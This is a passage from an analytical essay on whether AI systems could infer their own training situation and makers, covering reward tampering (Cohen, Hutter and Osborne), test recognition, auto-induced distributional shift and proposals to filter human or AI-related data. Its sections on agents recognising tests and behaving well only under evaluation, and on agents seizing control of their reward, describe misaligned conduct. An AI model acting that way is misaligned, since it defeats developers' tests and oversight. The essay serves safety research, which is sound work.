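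Christiano agrees that the inhabitants could not observe the output rule, but he thinks they could still do better than chance, because the machine is more likely to report simple or prominent features of their world, and they could control many of these at once. A LessWrong post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds that the inhabitants could not use the universal prior or simulate anyone else using it, at least not exactly, because no program can compute it. In the comments, the post's author argues that one has to check whether an idealised theory is accurate enough for each particular use.

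Both sides accept that reasoners could learn something about the machine that runs them from regularities in their own world. They disagree about how much this reveals about the machine's purpose. A masked protein model's score is hidden from it, much as the machine's output tape is hidden from those reasoners. A game agent can learn more about how it is scored if its designers include its past rewards in its input, as some do.

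### How people discovered what made them

Humans discovered natural selection, the process that shaped them, without being given any description of it. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the theory in 1858, and in 1871 Darwin applied it at length to humans. Ordinary human intelligence was therefore enough to infer the process and then to locate humans within it.

However, it took modern humans perhaps 300,000 years, most of them without writing. Language let each generation start with what earlier ones had learned. Darwin used geologists' evidence that the Earth was very old, specimens from a voyage around the world and letters from animal breeders. He and Wallace both took a central idea from Thomas Malthus's essay on population. A single person relying only on their own observations would almost certainly have failed.

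People were asking what made them long before Darwin. Most cultures believed in one or more creators, and their accounts contradicted one another. People had plants, animals and often fossils around them, but many stories fitted what they could see, and nobody had yet made the observations that would distinguish between those stories.

Darwin could compare humans with many other products of evolution. He could also watch selection on a small scale, because pigeon breeders choose which birds reproduce. A trained network's inputs usually include neither other networks nor examples of training. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves during training, but it evaluates each position without any record of games from earlier in training. An agent whose tasks included training small learners in a simulator would have evidence closer to what Darwin got from pigeons, without needing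 any text.

The comparison with humans therefore supports the possibility of such an inference more than the speed Yudkowsky imagines. His story gives an entire civilisation ten years to study each picture. A fast computer could shorten the thinking, but titotal points out that people worked out the laws of physics through centuries of experiments that isolated one variable at a time. A system that cannot run the right experiment might remain stuck however long it thinks. OneManyNone also observes that people had a head start because evolution had prepared their brains to learn language and recognise faces.

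### A map without a marker

Suppose that a reasoner overcomes all this and has a complete and correct description of the world, including a laboratory that is training networks. It still has to find out which of them it is. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows that a description can be perfect and still useless for this reason. Write the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

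1 10 11 100 101 110 111 …

The resulting string contains every finite sequence of digits, so somewhere it contains a full description of our universe. But one would already have to know that description to find it. Hutter compares the string to a perfect map that does not help people who do not know where they are.

His solution is to judge a theory together with the information that locates the observer in it. As *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises the rule, one should minimise

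length(theory of the world) + length(location of the observer)

A reasoner may need only a few bits of information to identify its own position. Picking out one of eight planets takes 3 bits, and one of a million networks takes about 20. But the reasoner needs evidence that distinguishes the candidates. If a million copies of the same network receive the same inputs, those inputs give a copy no evidence about which one it is.

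A commenter on titotal's essay thinks a reasoner with a webcam would need far more bits to describe its own viewpoint than to describe the laws of physics. It would have to specify that there is a camera, that the camera is on a planet like Earth and that the planet has apples. The reasoner might therefore prefer an incorrect theory with more complicated laws if that made its viewpoint easier to describe.

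Solomonoff induction handles part of this automatically. Its hypotheses have to produce the reasoner's inputs, so a good one will specify where in the world those inputs come from. That identifies the source of the inputs, such as a camera, but not the reasoner receiving them. A Solomonoff inductor also can't find itself exactly, because all its hypotheses are computable and it is not. The ideal that makes the first four steps plausible therefore fails at the fifth. A real system is a computable part of the world, so one of its hypotheses could include it, though perhaps only in outline.

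### Mistaking one's own outputs for evidence

Before a system can recognise itself as the source of certain outputs, it has to distinguish them from everything else in its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system that only learns to predict sequences may fail to make this distinction. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model trained on records of an expert who was told where the prize was, and always opened that box, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

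Now the model has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It picks at random, since the expert opened each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice as one of the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize. In symbols, let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the model opened:

- If the model treats the choice as evidence, P(θ = a | a) = 1.
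- If it treats the choice as its own, P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

The notation do(a) means that the model set a itself, so the choice is not evidence of what was true beforehand. Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. A system can learn about the world from the effects of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

They also tried this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose that the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

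| What the model has taken into account | Probability that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| Its choice of machine 3, treated as the expert's | 0.60 |
| That choice and the loss | 0.33 |
| The loss alone, with the choice treated as its own | 0.08 |

The deluded model is more confident in machine 3 after losing on it than it was before playing. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its choices as evidence tended to repeat them and mostly played a wrong machine in two runs. A model that treated its choices as its own explored more and came to favour the best machine in all three.

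Language models face the same problem when they continue a conversation, because they predict each new word from text that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. The problem is small when the rest of the input reveals the hidden facts. For example, a chess program sees the whole board, so it can play well without keeping track of which moves were its own.

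Training can also correct the problem. In Ortega and colleagues' proposed method, the system acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done at that point. The system learns to predict the expert's choice but continues from its own action. Recordings of experts are generally not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the system's mistakes. Some deployed language models seem to keep track of their own words, as Claude Opus 4.1 usually did in Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words.

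A system could learn this distinction without any human text, but it would still only know which outputs were its own. To identify itself as a particular learner, it would have to find those outputs in its picture of the world. Suppose that it can see the outputs of 1,000 networks and suspects that it is one of them. It produces 20 random binary digits and sees one network display the same 20. Before the test, the probability that it was that network was 1 in 1,000. A different network would match by chance only about once in a million tries, so the probability rises to

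0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 2^(−20)) ≈ 0.999

This is roughly what a person does when they wave at a row of security monitors to find out which one shows them. It requires the ability to act, a memory that lasts until the result appears, and a view of where the outputs end up. A masked protein model has none of these. A game agent often has the first two, but it cannot see its own network from inside the simulated world. It could learn that something outside the simulation chooses its moves, but it would have no other evidence about what that thing is.

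## When would training reward that inference?

Training changes a network's weights in whatever way improves its score, so the network doesn't learn everything an ideal reasoner could infer from its inputs. It will tend to model its makers, or itself as something they trained, only if this improves the score more than something simpler would. It might also learn this as a by-product of learning something else, but training would then do little to preserve it.

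### What a predictor gains from modelling its makers

A predictor's penalty for a token to which it gave probability p is −log₂ p bits. Information about its makers is worth however many bits it takes off the average. This quantity is called conditional mutual information:

I(Y; M | F) = H(Y | F) − H(Y | F, M)

Y is the next token, F is the set of features the model already uses, and M is whatever it could infer about the people who collected its data. H(Y | F) is the lowest average penalty the model could reach with F alone, and H(Y | F, M) is the lowest it could reach with both.

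Suppose 1% of tokens depend on the curators' habits, and knowing those habits saves 0.5 bits on each. The gain is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 bits per token, or 5 billion bits over a trillion tokens. For an ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction, the savings would offset a 10,000-bit description of the curators within 2 million tokens. For a network that otherwise needs 3 bits per token, the gain is about 0.17%, which is small but probably still enough for a large model to learn from.

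However, the network could get most of this gain from a table of biases, B. The table might record that mouse proteins are common, that one archive drops near-copies and that another puts the same notice at the end of every page. The total gain divides into two parts:

I(Y; B, M | F) = I(Y; B | F) + I(Y; M | F, B)

If the table captures 98% of the gain, it saves 0.0049 bits per token. Understanding the curators then saves only another 0.0001 bits per token, or 100 million bits over the trillion tokens.

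The 98% is invented, like the other numbers, but there are reasons to expect a high figure. Curators repeat their habits, so the model can learn each one by counting. The dataset is also fixed, so the model never has to predict what the curators would have done in other circumstances, which is where understanding them would help most. A table of 100,000 entries at 100 bits each would need little more than a megabyte, and a network with a billion weights has room for that. Each entry also lowers the penalty as soon as the model learns it, whereas a partial theory of the curators may not lower it at all.

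A theory would do better on cases the table doesn't cover. If every document came from a new curator, the model would have to infer that person's habits from the first few lines, and a general idea of how curators choose would help. A very small network might also save space by storing one common cause instead of many entries. Protein databases probably offer little of either advantage, because the habits of the same few archives and laboratories recur throughout.

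The people who produce the tokens are usually much more useful to model than the people who collect them. In Karvonen's chess records, the players' skill affected nearly every move, and the network learned to estimate it. The person who compiled the database affected only which games were in it.

Self-location helps a predictor even less. If S is which network is receiving the data, then I(Y; S | F, M) = 0, because protein sequences are the same whichever network receives them. Some facts about the training program do help. For example, some protein models have to restore letters that the program has swapped for random ones, so they benefit from learning how often it does this, but a single number is enough to represent that rate. A language model might gain more from S if its data included descriptions of itself or its own earlier output. But Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether predicting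 the next token gives even language models a reason to have much of a self-concept.

### When predictions change the later data

The calculations for a fixed dataset no longer apply once a model's outputs affect the data it sees next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting clicks better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

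Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. A present incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to perform that behaviour at above-chance rates, and hidden otherwise. For a model that learns from independent examples in a fixed collection, the incentive to change its inputs isn't present.

In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and reduces later error by σ², the variance of the other number. Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this strategy, because each update depends only on how changing the weights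 would affect the current error.

The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned that strategy. The copying step compares learners after their earlier predictions have had time to affect their scores, so it can favour a sacrifice that gradient descent would correct.

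In a second experiment, each learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next step's reward by a full point. The learners were supposed to value only the immediate reward and so never cooperate, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs without any population. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate just when its previous cooperation was raising its reward, which made cooperation look better than it was.

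To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from each sacrifice. This worked well in the two small experiments but not in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made users' interests drift faster, though only with learners that were more than 60% accurate.

In the cooperation game, the learners trained in populations had only one adjustable number each, so they can't have represented their training in any interesting sense. They still exploited a feature of it, because Krueger and colleagues' procedure kept copying whichever learners scored well. An incentive that involves the training process can therefore shape a learner's behaviour even if the learner does no process inference. A real benefit can also have no effect on a learner if the training algorithm doesn't respond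 to it.

### When recognising a test pays

Suppose that a fraction p of an agent's episodes are tests. Let T(a) be the reward for action a in a test and D(a) the reward for the same action in other episodes. The weights w_T and w_D represent how much each kind of episode affects which behaviour training keeps. The value of being able to tell them apart is

V = p w_T max T(a) + (1 − p) w_D max D(a) − max [p w_T T(a) + (1 − p) w_D D(a)]

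The first two terms give the score of an agent that picks the best action for each kind of episode, and the last gives the score of an agent that has to use one action for both. V is zero if the same action is best in both kinds of episode or if either weight is zero. Even when V is positive, training rewards detecting tests only if V exceeds whatever the agent gives up to detect them.

For example, suppose 10% of episodes are tests. A shortcut earns 10 points in ordinary episodes but loses 20 in tests, while doing the job properly earns 6 in both. If every episode counts equally, an agent that never takes the shortcut averages 6 points and one that always takes it averages 7. An agent that recognises tests, and takes the shortcut only in ordinary episodes, averages 9.6, a gain of 2.6 points per episode over always taking it. Recognising tests would gain the agent nothing if only one kind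 of episode counted, because it would do best by always working properly if only tests counted and by always taking the shortcut if only ordinary episodes did.

The Avida organisms that "played dead" met the condition. Performing the rewarded calculations got an organism deleted in the test but gave it more offspring in the main environment, and both outcomes affected which programs spread.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often doesn't meet this condition. If developers train an agent first and test it afterwards, the test results don't change its weights, so w_T is zero. The agent might well score higher by behaving differently in tests, but training can't teach it to do so.

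The condition can hold when all the episodes that differ are part of training. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a capable system could use differences in its inputs to tell whether it is training in the real world, on recorded data or in a simulator, and then judge which misbehaviour its developers would penalise. They also warn that penalising bad behaviour can reward subtler versions of it, because training removes only the cases that supervisors catch. Neither mechanism requires the system to know what happens after training. The system could learn the difference between training and deployment from reward only if deployment episodes also affected its weights, as they would if developers kept training it on conversations with users.

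Both weights are zero for a frozen model's own learning, but the model keeps any ability to recognise tests that it learned earlier. Developers can still select among frozen models, for example by training ten and releasing the one that does best in tests and with early users. Choosing one of ten conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a single choice could favour an existing test detector but could hardly create one. Many rounds of choosing and retraining could have a larger effect, as in population-based training.

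A frozen model that already pursued some goal might also recognise a test and use that knowledge to advance the goal, without further training. The benefit of recognising the test would depend on the goal.

### Would an advanced agent investigate its reward?

An agent that plans ahead might form beliefs about its reward as well as being shaped by it. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would form several hypotheses about where its reward comes from and then test them.

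Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Two models of the world explain the agent's past rewards equally well:

- The distal model: the reward equals the number on the box.
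- The proximal model: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Ordinary experience can't separate the two models, because the number on the box has always matched the number the camera sees. The agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the paper, so it would abandon the distal model and start trying to control what the camera sees.

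The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding things out.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
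4. Experiments cost little compared with what it could gain from them.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It would probably beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it could win.

The last two support Cohen and colleagues' most alarming conclusion, that the agent would take over the world's resources to protect its reward. Only the first four matter for process inference.

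Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 can be combined into a rough calculation. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step it would get if that model were true, H the number of future steps it cares about and c the cost of the experiment. The experiment is worthwhile if

q × g × H > c

With q = 1%, g = 0.3 and c = 1, the experiment is worth running if the agent optimizes reward over more than 333 future steps, so an agent that optimizes only the next five rewards should skip it. If q were one in a billion, the experiment would be worthwhile only over more than 3 billion steps.

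Cohen accepts both kinds of exception. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead breaks assumption 4, because an experiment would take up too much of the time it cares about. A chess agent breaks assumption 3, because "I get a reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about Earth and a computer simulating a chess game. It's also hard to see how the agent could test the difference through chess moves.

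According to Cohen, the proximal model takes little extra modeling once an agent's work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. The argument doesn't require the agent to have read about AI, but assumption 3 is most plausible in a world full of human-made machines. An agent in a simulated forest would first have to invent the idea of hardware, and might still give it a very low probability.

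Developers could try to rule out the proximal model by pressing a button whenever a reward shouldn't count. Cohen points out that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer version, in which reward is what the camera records unless someone is pressing the button. He leaves open whether enough such corrections could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight.

### Objections to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

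Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether training would make an agent care about reward at all. He is concerned with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of rewarded actions without building a separate model of the environment. In its basic form, the update follows

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × R]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action that the agent took in situation sₜ, and R is the total reward for the episode. R scales the change to the weights, but the network never has to receive it as an input or represent it. Turner would call an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably preferred reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

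A host of Hear This Idea compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog has to learn that a breeding programme exists.

Cohen replies in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay that builds on the paper. He imagines an agent that has to play a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to find out what earns points, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal. He argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere.

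This seems right for agents whose goals change and that can see their score. It is much weaker for an agent that always has the same task or never sees its reward during training. Cohen accepts that a narrow agent could get excellent rewards at chess just by trying to win. For very advanced agents in the real world, his deliberately optimistic estimate is a 25% chance that assumption 3 would fail for at least 35% of the agents whose developers took no care to avoid the assumption. This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and no experiment supports it.

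Other critics accept that an agent might work out where its reward comes from but doubt that it would tamper with the reward. A commenter on Cohen's *AI X-risk >35%* essay compares the agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses them because he knows they would change what he cares about. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues that reward is evidence about what is valuable, just as an image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. An agent that had manufactured its own reward could therefore discount it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

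Neither objection undermines the process inference. In de Font Reaulx's version, the agent has an extra reason to find out where its reward comes from, because it has to identify which rewards to discount.

Even a design meant to remove the incentive to tamper can involve some inference of this kind. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe an idealised agent that, given one further assumption, eventually learns that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward. The agent therefore has no reason to try, but it has learned a true fact about its own position. The argument is less likely to apply to systems that only imitate people, since they don't plan for reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human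 extinction.

### Do useful systems need to know their situation?

Carlsmith expects many advanced systems to become situationally aware for a more practical reason. People want help from systems that understand what is going on. His extreme example is a robot butler. It has to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so that it can arrange appointments, and what its abilities are so that it can judge which jobs to accept. He thinks much of this also applies to an assistant without a body that answers emails and works on its user's computer. If such an assistant can browse the internet, it may also come across information about the company that built it and how that company trains its models.

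Ngo and colleagues give similar reasons why reinforcement learning from human feedback would reward a model's knowledge of itself. A model that can tell what it does and doesn't know can give better-calibrated answers. Understanding what people usually want from machine learning systems and how such systems tend to fail would also help it follow requests.

Carlsmith grants that some valuable work may not need this knowledge. He mentions coding and, more tentatively, some safety research, such as patching security holes or helping to work out what happens inside networks. His point applies best to short, self-contained programming problems. In a long project, a system would benefit from keeping track of which changes it had made, which tools it could use and how reliable its own work was.

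Much of what the butler needs to know concerns its body, its abilities and its surroundings, and it could know all this without representing itself as a trained network. An assistant that has to explain its own failures, or decide whether another copy of itself could do a job better, is closer to full situational awareness. But such assistants also deal with people all day, so Carlsmith's argument is strongest for systems that would be very hard to build without human-centered data. It gives little reason to expect the same awareness in a protein model.

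### A protein model, a game agent and an open-ended learner

Suppose all three systems train without any text about AI. The open-ended learner is a hypothetical agent that constantly faces new tasks and has to work out what each one requires.

| Premise | Protein model | Game agent | Open-ended learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling its makers beats a table of biases | Probably very rarely | Only if it helps predict bugs or new levels | Plausibly, if the same people design many tasks |
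| Its outputs affect its later inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests and other episodes reward different actions, and both affect training | No | Only if developers mix them | Only if developers mix them |
| It sees evidence about its reward | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| It could test hypotheses about the source of its reward | No | Rarely | Often |
| It would take the proximal model seriously | No | Not in chess | Perhaps, if its world contains machines |

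Nearly every premise is false for the protein model. Its best guess at a hidden letter is the same whether or not somebody is testing it. Greater intelligence would help it predict proteins, but training would still not reward knowledge of its own situation.

A game agent can act and observe the results, so training can reward it for recognising any hidden condition that affects its score. Developers could quite easily reward test detection, even by accident, if they penalised cheating only in levels with a recognisable layout. The agent would then score higher if it could tell those levels from the others, but training probably wouldn't reward it for working out why cheating was penalised only in some levels.

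An open-ended learner would have more use for that question. If the same designers wrote thousands of its tasks, it couldn't rely on a list of past solutions for long, and knowing what those designers tend to reward would help with the next task. It would also get regular practice at treating feedback as evidence about a hidden goal, as in Cohen's series of video games. But knowing that it was in training would help it only if its score depended on this. Most training rewards an agent for the current episode and changes the weights afterwards, so the effect of its behaviour on its later weights doesn't count towards its score. That effect would count if developers compared agents over periods that included several updates, as Krueger and colleagues did with population-based training.

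## Can a developer prevent such awareness by keeping human data out?

Some safety researchers have proposed building systems that never learn about people, or at least never learn about AI, so that they would be less able to deceive anyone. Some newer companies also want to leave human data out, but because they think it limits what AI can achieve. Neither group controls everything a system might learn. Information about its situation could reach a restricted system by three routes:

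- Training data: the system learns from text, records or other examples that developers collected beforehand.
- Inputs during use: a user, a document or a search tool supplies something that the training data left out.
- Consequences of its actions: the system acts, observes the results or receives a reward, and learns from them.

A signal inside the network, such as dropout, can also be evidence, but the system would still have to learn what it means through one of these routes.

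### A system that studies only science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a system that developers would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure that the system never modelled anything outside these problems. Without a detailed model of human behaviour, the system should be much worse at tricking people.

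Hubinger does not discuss whether the model would know it was in training. But the model could hardly meet his sandbox condition while thinking about its developers or the computer it ran on, since both are outside the sandbox. His condition is therefore stricter than a restriction on data, because it also rules out a model that works out its situation on its own.

Checking that a model met this condition would be hard. For a chatbot, researchers can build a probe from prompts that mention an evaluator, but there is no obvious way to get examples of a theorem prover representing its developers. Researchers could train a probe to separate test problems from training problems, but it might detect only a difference in layout, as some probes of language models do.

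Hubinger doubts that the condition would be enough even if it held. A model limited to scientific problems could still create another model without that limit. For example, it might solve an engineering problem by designing a controller that learns about the outside world from its own sensors. He suggests either preventing the model from doing any optimisation of its own, meaning any internal search for outputs that best serve some objective, or making sure that any such search judges outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. He hopes both would be easier in a model that doesn't represent people, because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent.

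Choosing the data would also be harder than it sounds. Science and engineering data includes computer science, so developers would have to remove material on machine learning, along with the prefaces and historical notes in textbooks. Formal mathematics contains much less about people, although people still decided which theorems were worth proving.

Hubinger thinks STEM AI could bring enormous economic benefits by solving problems such as protein folding. But it is the only one of his 11 proposals that could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. It might even increase the danger by producing technology that made powerful AI easier to build but no safer.

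Since 2020 the field has largely moved toward training on human data. Most general-purpose AI systems that help scientists today are language models that were trained on much of the web before they were applied to scientific problems. Training them further on mathematics would not put them in the sandbox, because they would keep much of what they had learned from the web. AlphaFold and Evo 2 are closer to Hubinger's design, but each works with a narrow range of data and neither can reason about science in general.

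AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, according to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025).

### Doing without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant make a broader case for systems that don't model human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Their main argument is that audits of such systems are more reliable. They imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible. This is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good if the system knows nothing about human judgement. But a system that has learned what people approve of may have found a bad design that appeals to them. Kumar and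 Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of learning the subject.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 80% of the designs are good and that reviewers approve all of those. If b is the share of bad designs that they also approve, then

P(good | approved) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2b)

With b at 10%, 98% of approved designs are good. If the system has learned to please its reviewers and b rises to 70%, only 85% of approved designs are good. These numbers are invented, but they show how an audit can become less reliable even though the designs are no worse on average.

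A system can mislead an audit in this way without much situational awareness. It needs a model of the people who judge its work, which is process inference, but it doesn't have to represent itself as a trained network or the city as imaginary. Removing text about AI would do little to prevent the problem, because a language model could still learn what impresses people from novels, advertisements and school essays.

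Kumar and Garrabrant admit that keeping human models out doesn't make audits fully independent. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers will probably change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems with flaws that reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker than the pressure on a system that models human approval directly.

They acknowledge that many useful tasks concern people, so even a request for a transport system reveals something about them. Puzzles can also contain information about whoever designed them. It is also unclear how a system that only proves theorems would lead to a better future for anyone. They mention the option of training an AI in a program-generated virtual world, where it would be much less likely to develop models of people than if it learned from human text and video.

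Critics object that keeping human data out gives up a valuable kind of supervision. If people inspect a system's reasoning and correct it, the system will tend to learn about those people. Ratings alone had a similar effect in the claw experiment. Developers who want to prevent this have to rely on automatic scores, which can leave out things a human supervisor would notice.

### Removing AI research from the training data

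A more limited proposal, from 2023, keeps most human text and removes research on AI. To behave well only until its release, a model with hidden goals would need to know that it was in training, roughly how training works, what its supervisors reward, and that they would restrict it less after release. If they also examined its activations, it would help to know how. Much of the writing on these subjects is in a few places, such as archives of machine learning papers and forums about AI safety, so developers could remove it easily. It makes up only a small part of a training set with trillions of words.

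Filtering would probably do the most harm to safety research, because some laboratories want AI systems to help with it. Supporters of filtering answer that developers could train a filtered model, check that it is safe, and only then teach it about alignment, while still withholding the details of their own tests. But this order weakens the checks. Their results are easier to trust because the model hasn't yet learned about AI, and the later training would give it that knowledge.

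Filtering also leaves the other two routes open. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained took on the role of an AI when its prompt included a single sentence telling it to, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts left out of their training data when a prompt supplied them. An assistant with a search tool could look up the company that made it, and human feedback could still teach it to call itself an AI.

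Carlsmith also objects that information becomes harder to keep from a model as the model becomes more sophisticated, because it may infer what is missing from what remains. For example, a filter might remove every paper on neural networks but miss job advertisements for people to rate a computer's answers, or news reports about authors who sued a company for copying their books. A strong reasoner might infer from these what was removed. Developers could end the training data at an earlier date, as Levine and colleagues did with talkie, but a stronger model might require a still earlier date, and each earlier date would leave the model knowing less about the modern world.

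Carlsmith still thinks it is important to explore ways of avoiding situational awareness, although he does not want to rely on them. He also sees value in shaping a model's goals before it becomes aware of its situation. Filtering seems reasonable for this purpose, because it would only have to delay the model's awareness until that part of training was over. Developers would need a good test of awareness during training to know whether it had done so.

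### Systems that learn from experience

David Silver led the research behind AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped to found the field of reinforcement learning. In their essay, Silver and Sutton argue that human data alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important areas. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, and they list four differences from earlier language models:

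1. The agent has one continuous stream of experience that may last for years, instead of many short conversations.
2. It acts on the world and observes it directly, for example by running code or controlling laboratory equipment.
3. Its rewards come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or the strength of a new material, and not from an expert's opinion of its plan.
4. It learns its own ways of planning and reasoning, which may not resemble human thought.

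Agents that learn from experience would not necessarily learn without people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes humans. In their examples, a health assistant follows a user's sleep for months and a tutor adapts to a student over years. They also suggest that users could report how satisfied they were and a second network could adjust the reward to match. Such a reward would encourage an agent to learn what its users wanted, and the agent would probably encounter a lot of text about AI online.

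Several of these features would also remove obstacles that keep today's game agents from learning about their own training. An agent with a continuous stream of experience, for example, might be able to compare its behaviour before and after a weight update. Silver and Sutton also want agents to pursue long-term goals and to build a world model that predicts the results of their actions, including their rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument implies that an agent with a long future ahead of it has more to gain from an experiment that reveals where its reward comes from.

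Silver's company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia invested in the company, describe an agent that has no pretraining or human examples to imitate and learns only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it." NVIDIA, which is helping to build the computing system, expects the agent's experience to be very different from human language. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which has a similar aim, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

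Silver's company is well funded but has apparently published no results. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), which calls the round Europe's largest seed investment ever. The British government's investment fund Sovereign AI (2026) also backed it. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its infrastructure, as reported in Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026), and by September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders.

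The best evidence for training without human data still comes from games. Huang and Lin say that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, reached an Elo rating above 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the earlier system. Leaving out human data therefore did no lasting harm to performance in Go, where the rules are simple and the winner is clear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not progress from simulators to open-ended real-world problems, and that training on human data gave language models a much wider range of abilities.

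If Ineffable succeeds, its agent may become aware of its situation. Huang and Lin hope that the agent will rediscover language, science and technology, and even design new computers. An agent that had invented computers and learning algorithms would have the main concepts that data filtering is meant to keep from a language model. It would already know what a trained network is, though it would still have to apply that knowledge to itself.

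A world built for teaching may also contain more clues about its makers than one built only to be realistic. For example, if the designers make tasks harder whenever the agent improves, the agent could predict its next task better by inferring that something is measuring its skill. A simple rule such as "tasks get harder after I succeed" might work almost as well, but that rule already refers to the agent's own performance. It is a small step towards self-location, and the agent could learn it without any human text.

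### Watching agents in a simulator

Silver and Sutton make three main suggestions about safety, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Agents in the real world could notice unintended consequences and adjust, users could help correct the reward, and slow processes such as medical studies would limit how fast an agent could act. The first two let the agent learn from people's reactions, so they may improve its behaviour and also give it information about the people who supervise it.

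Developers of simulator-trained agents could also watch how the agents behave in simulation before letting them act outside it. They could stage emergencies, offer chances to cheat, or put weaker agents in the way and see how the stronger ones treat them. But these tests are good evidence about later behaviour only if the agents would behave the same way when nobody was testing them.

Let r be the chance that an agent does something harmful in a situation that it takes to be ordinary. Let d be the chance that it recognises a staged situation as a test, and suppose that it always behaves well when it does. The probability that n staged situations reveal nothing is

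[1 − (1 − d) × r]ⁿ

If r is 1%, an agent that never recognises a test has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without doing any harm. An agent that recognises 95% of them has an 86% chance. A perfect record would look the same to the developers in both cases, so they could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

An agent that has never left its simulator may be unable to tell simulation from reality, but it could still learn to tell staged situations from the rest of its simulated experience, as the digital organisms in Avida evolved to do.

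Training may favour agents that make this distinction if developers penalise harmful behaviour in the tests or delete the agents responsible. Developers could limit the problem by reserving some tests for the final decision about whether to release the agent, and never using those results to train or select its successors.

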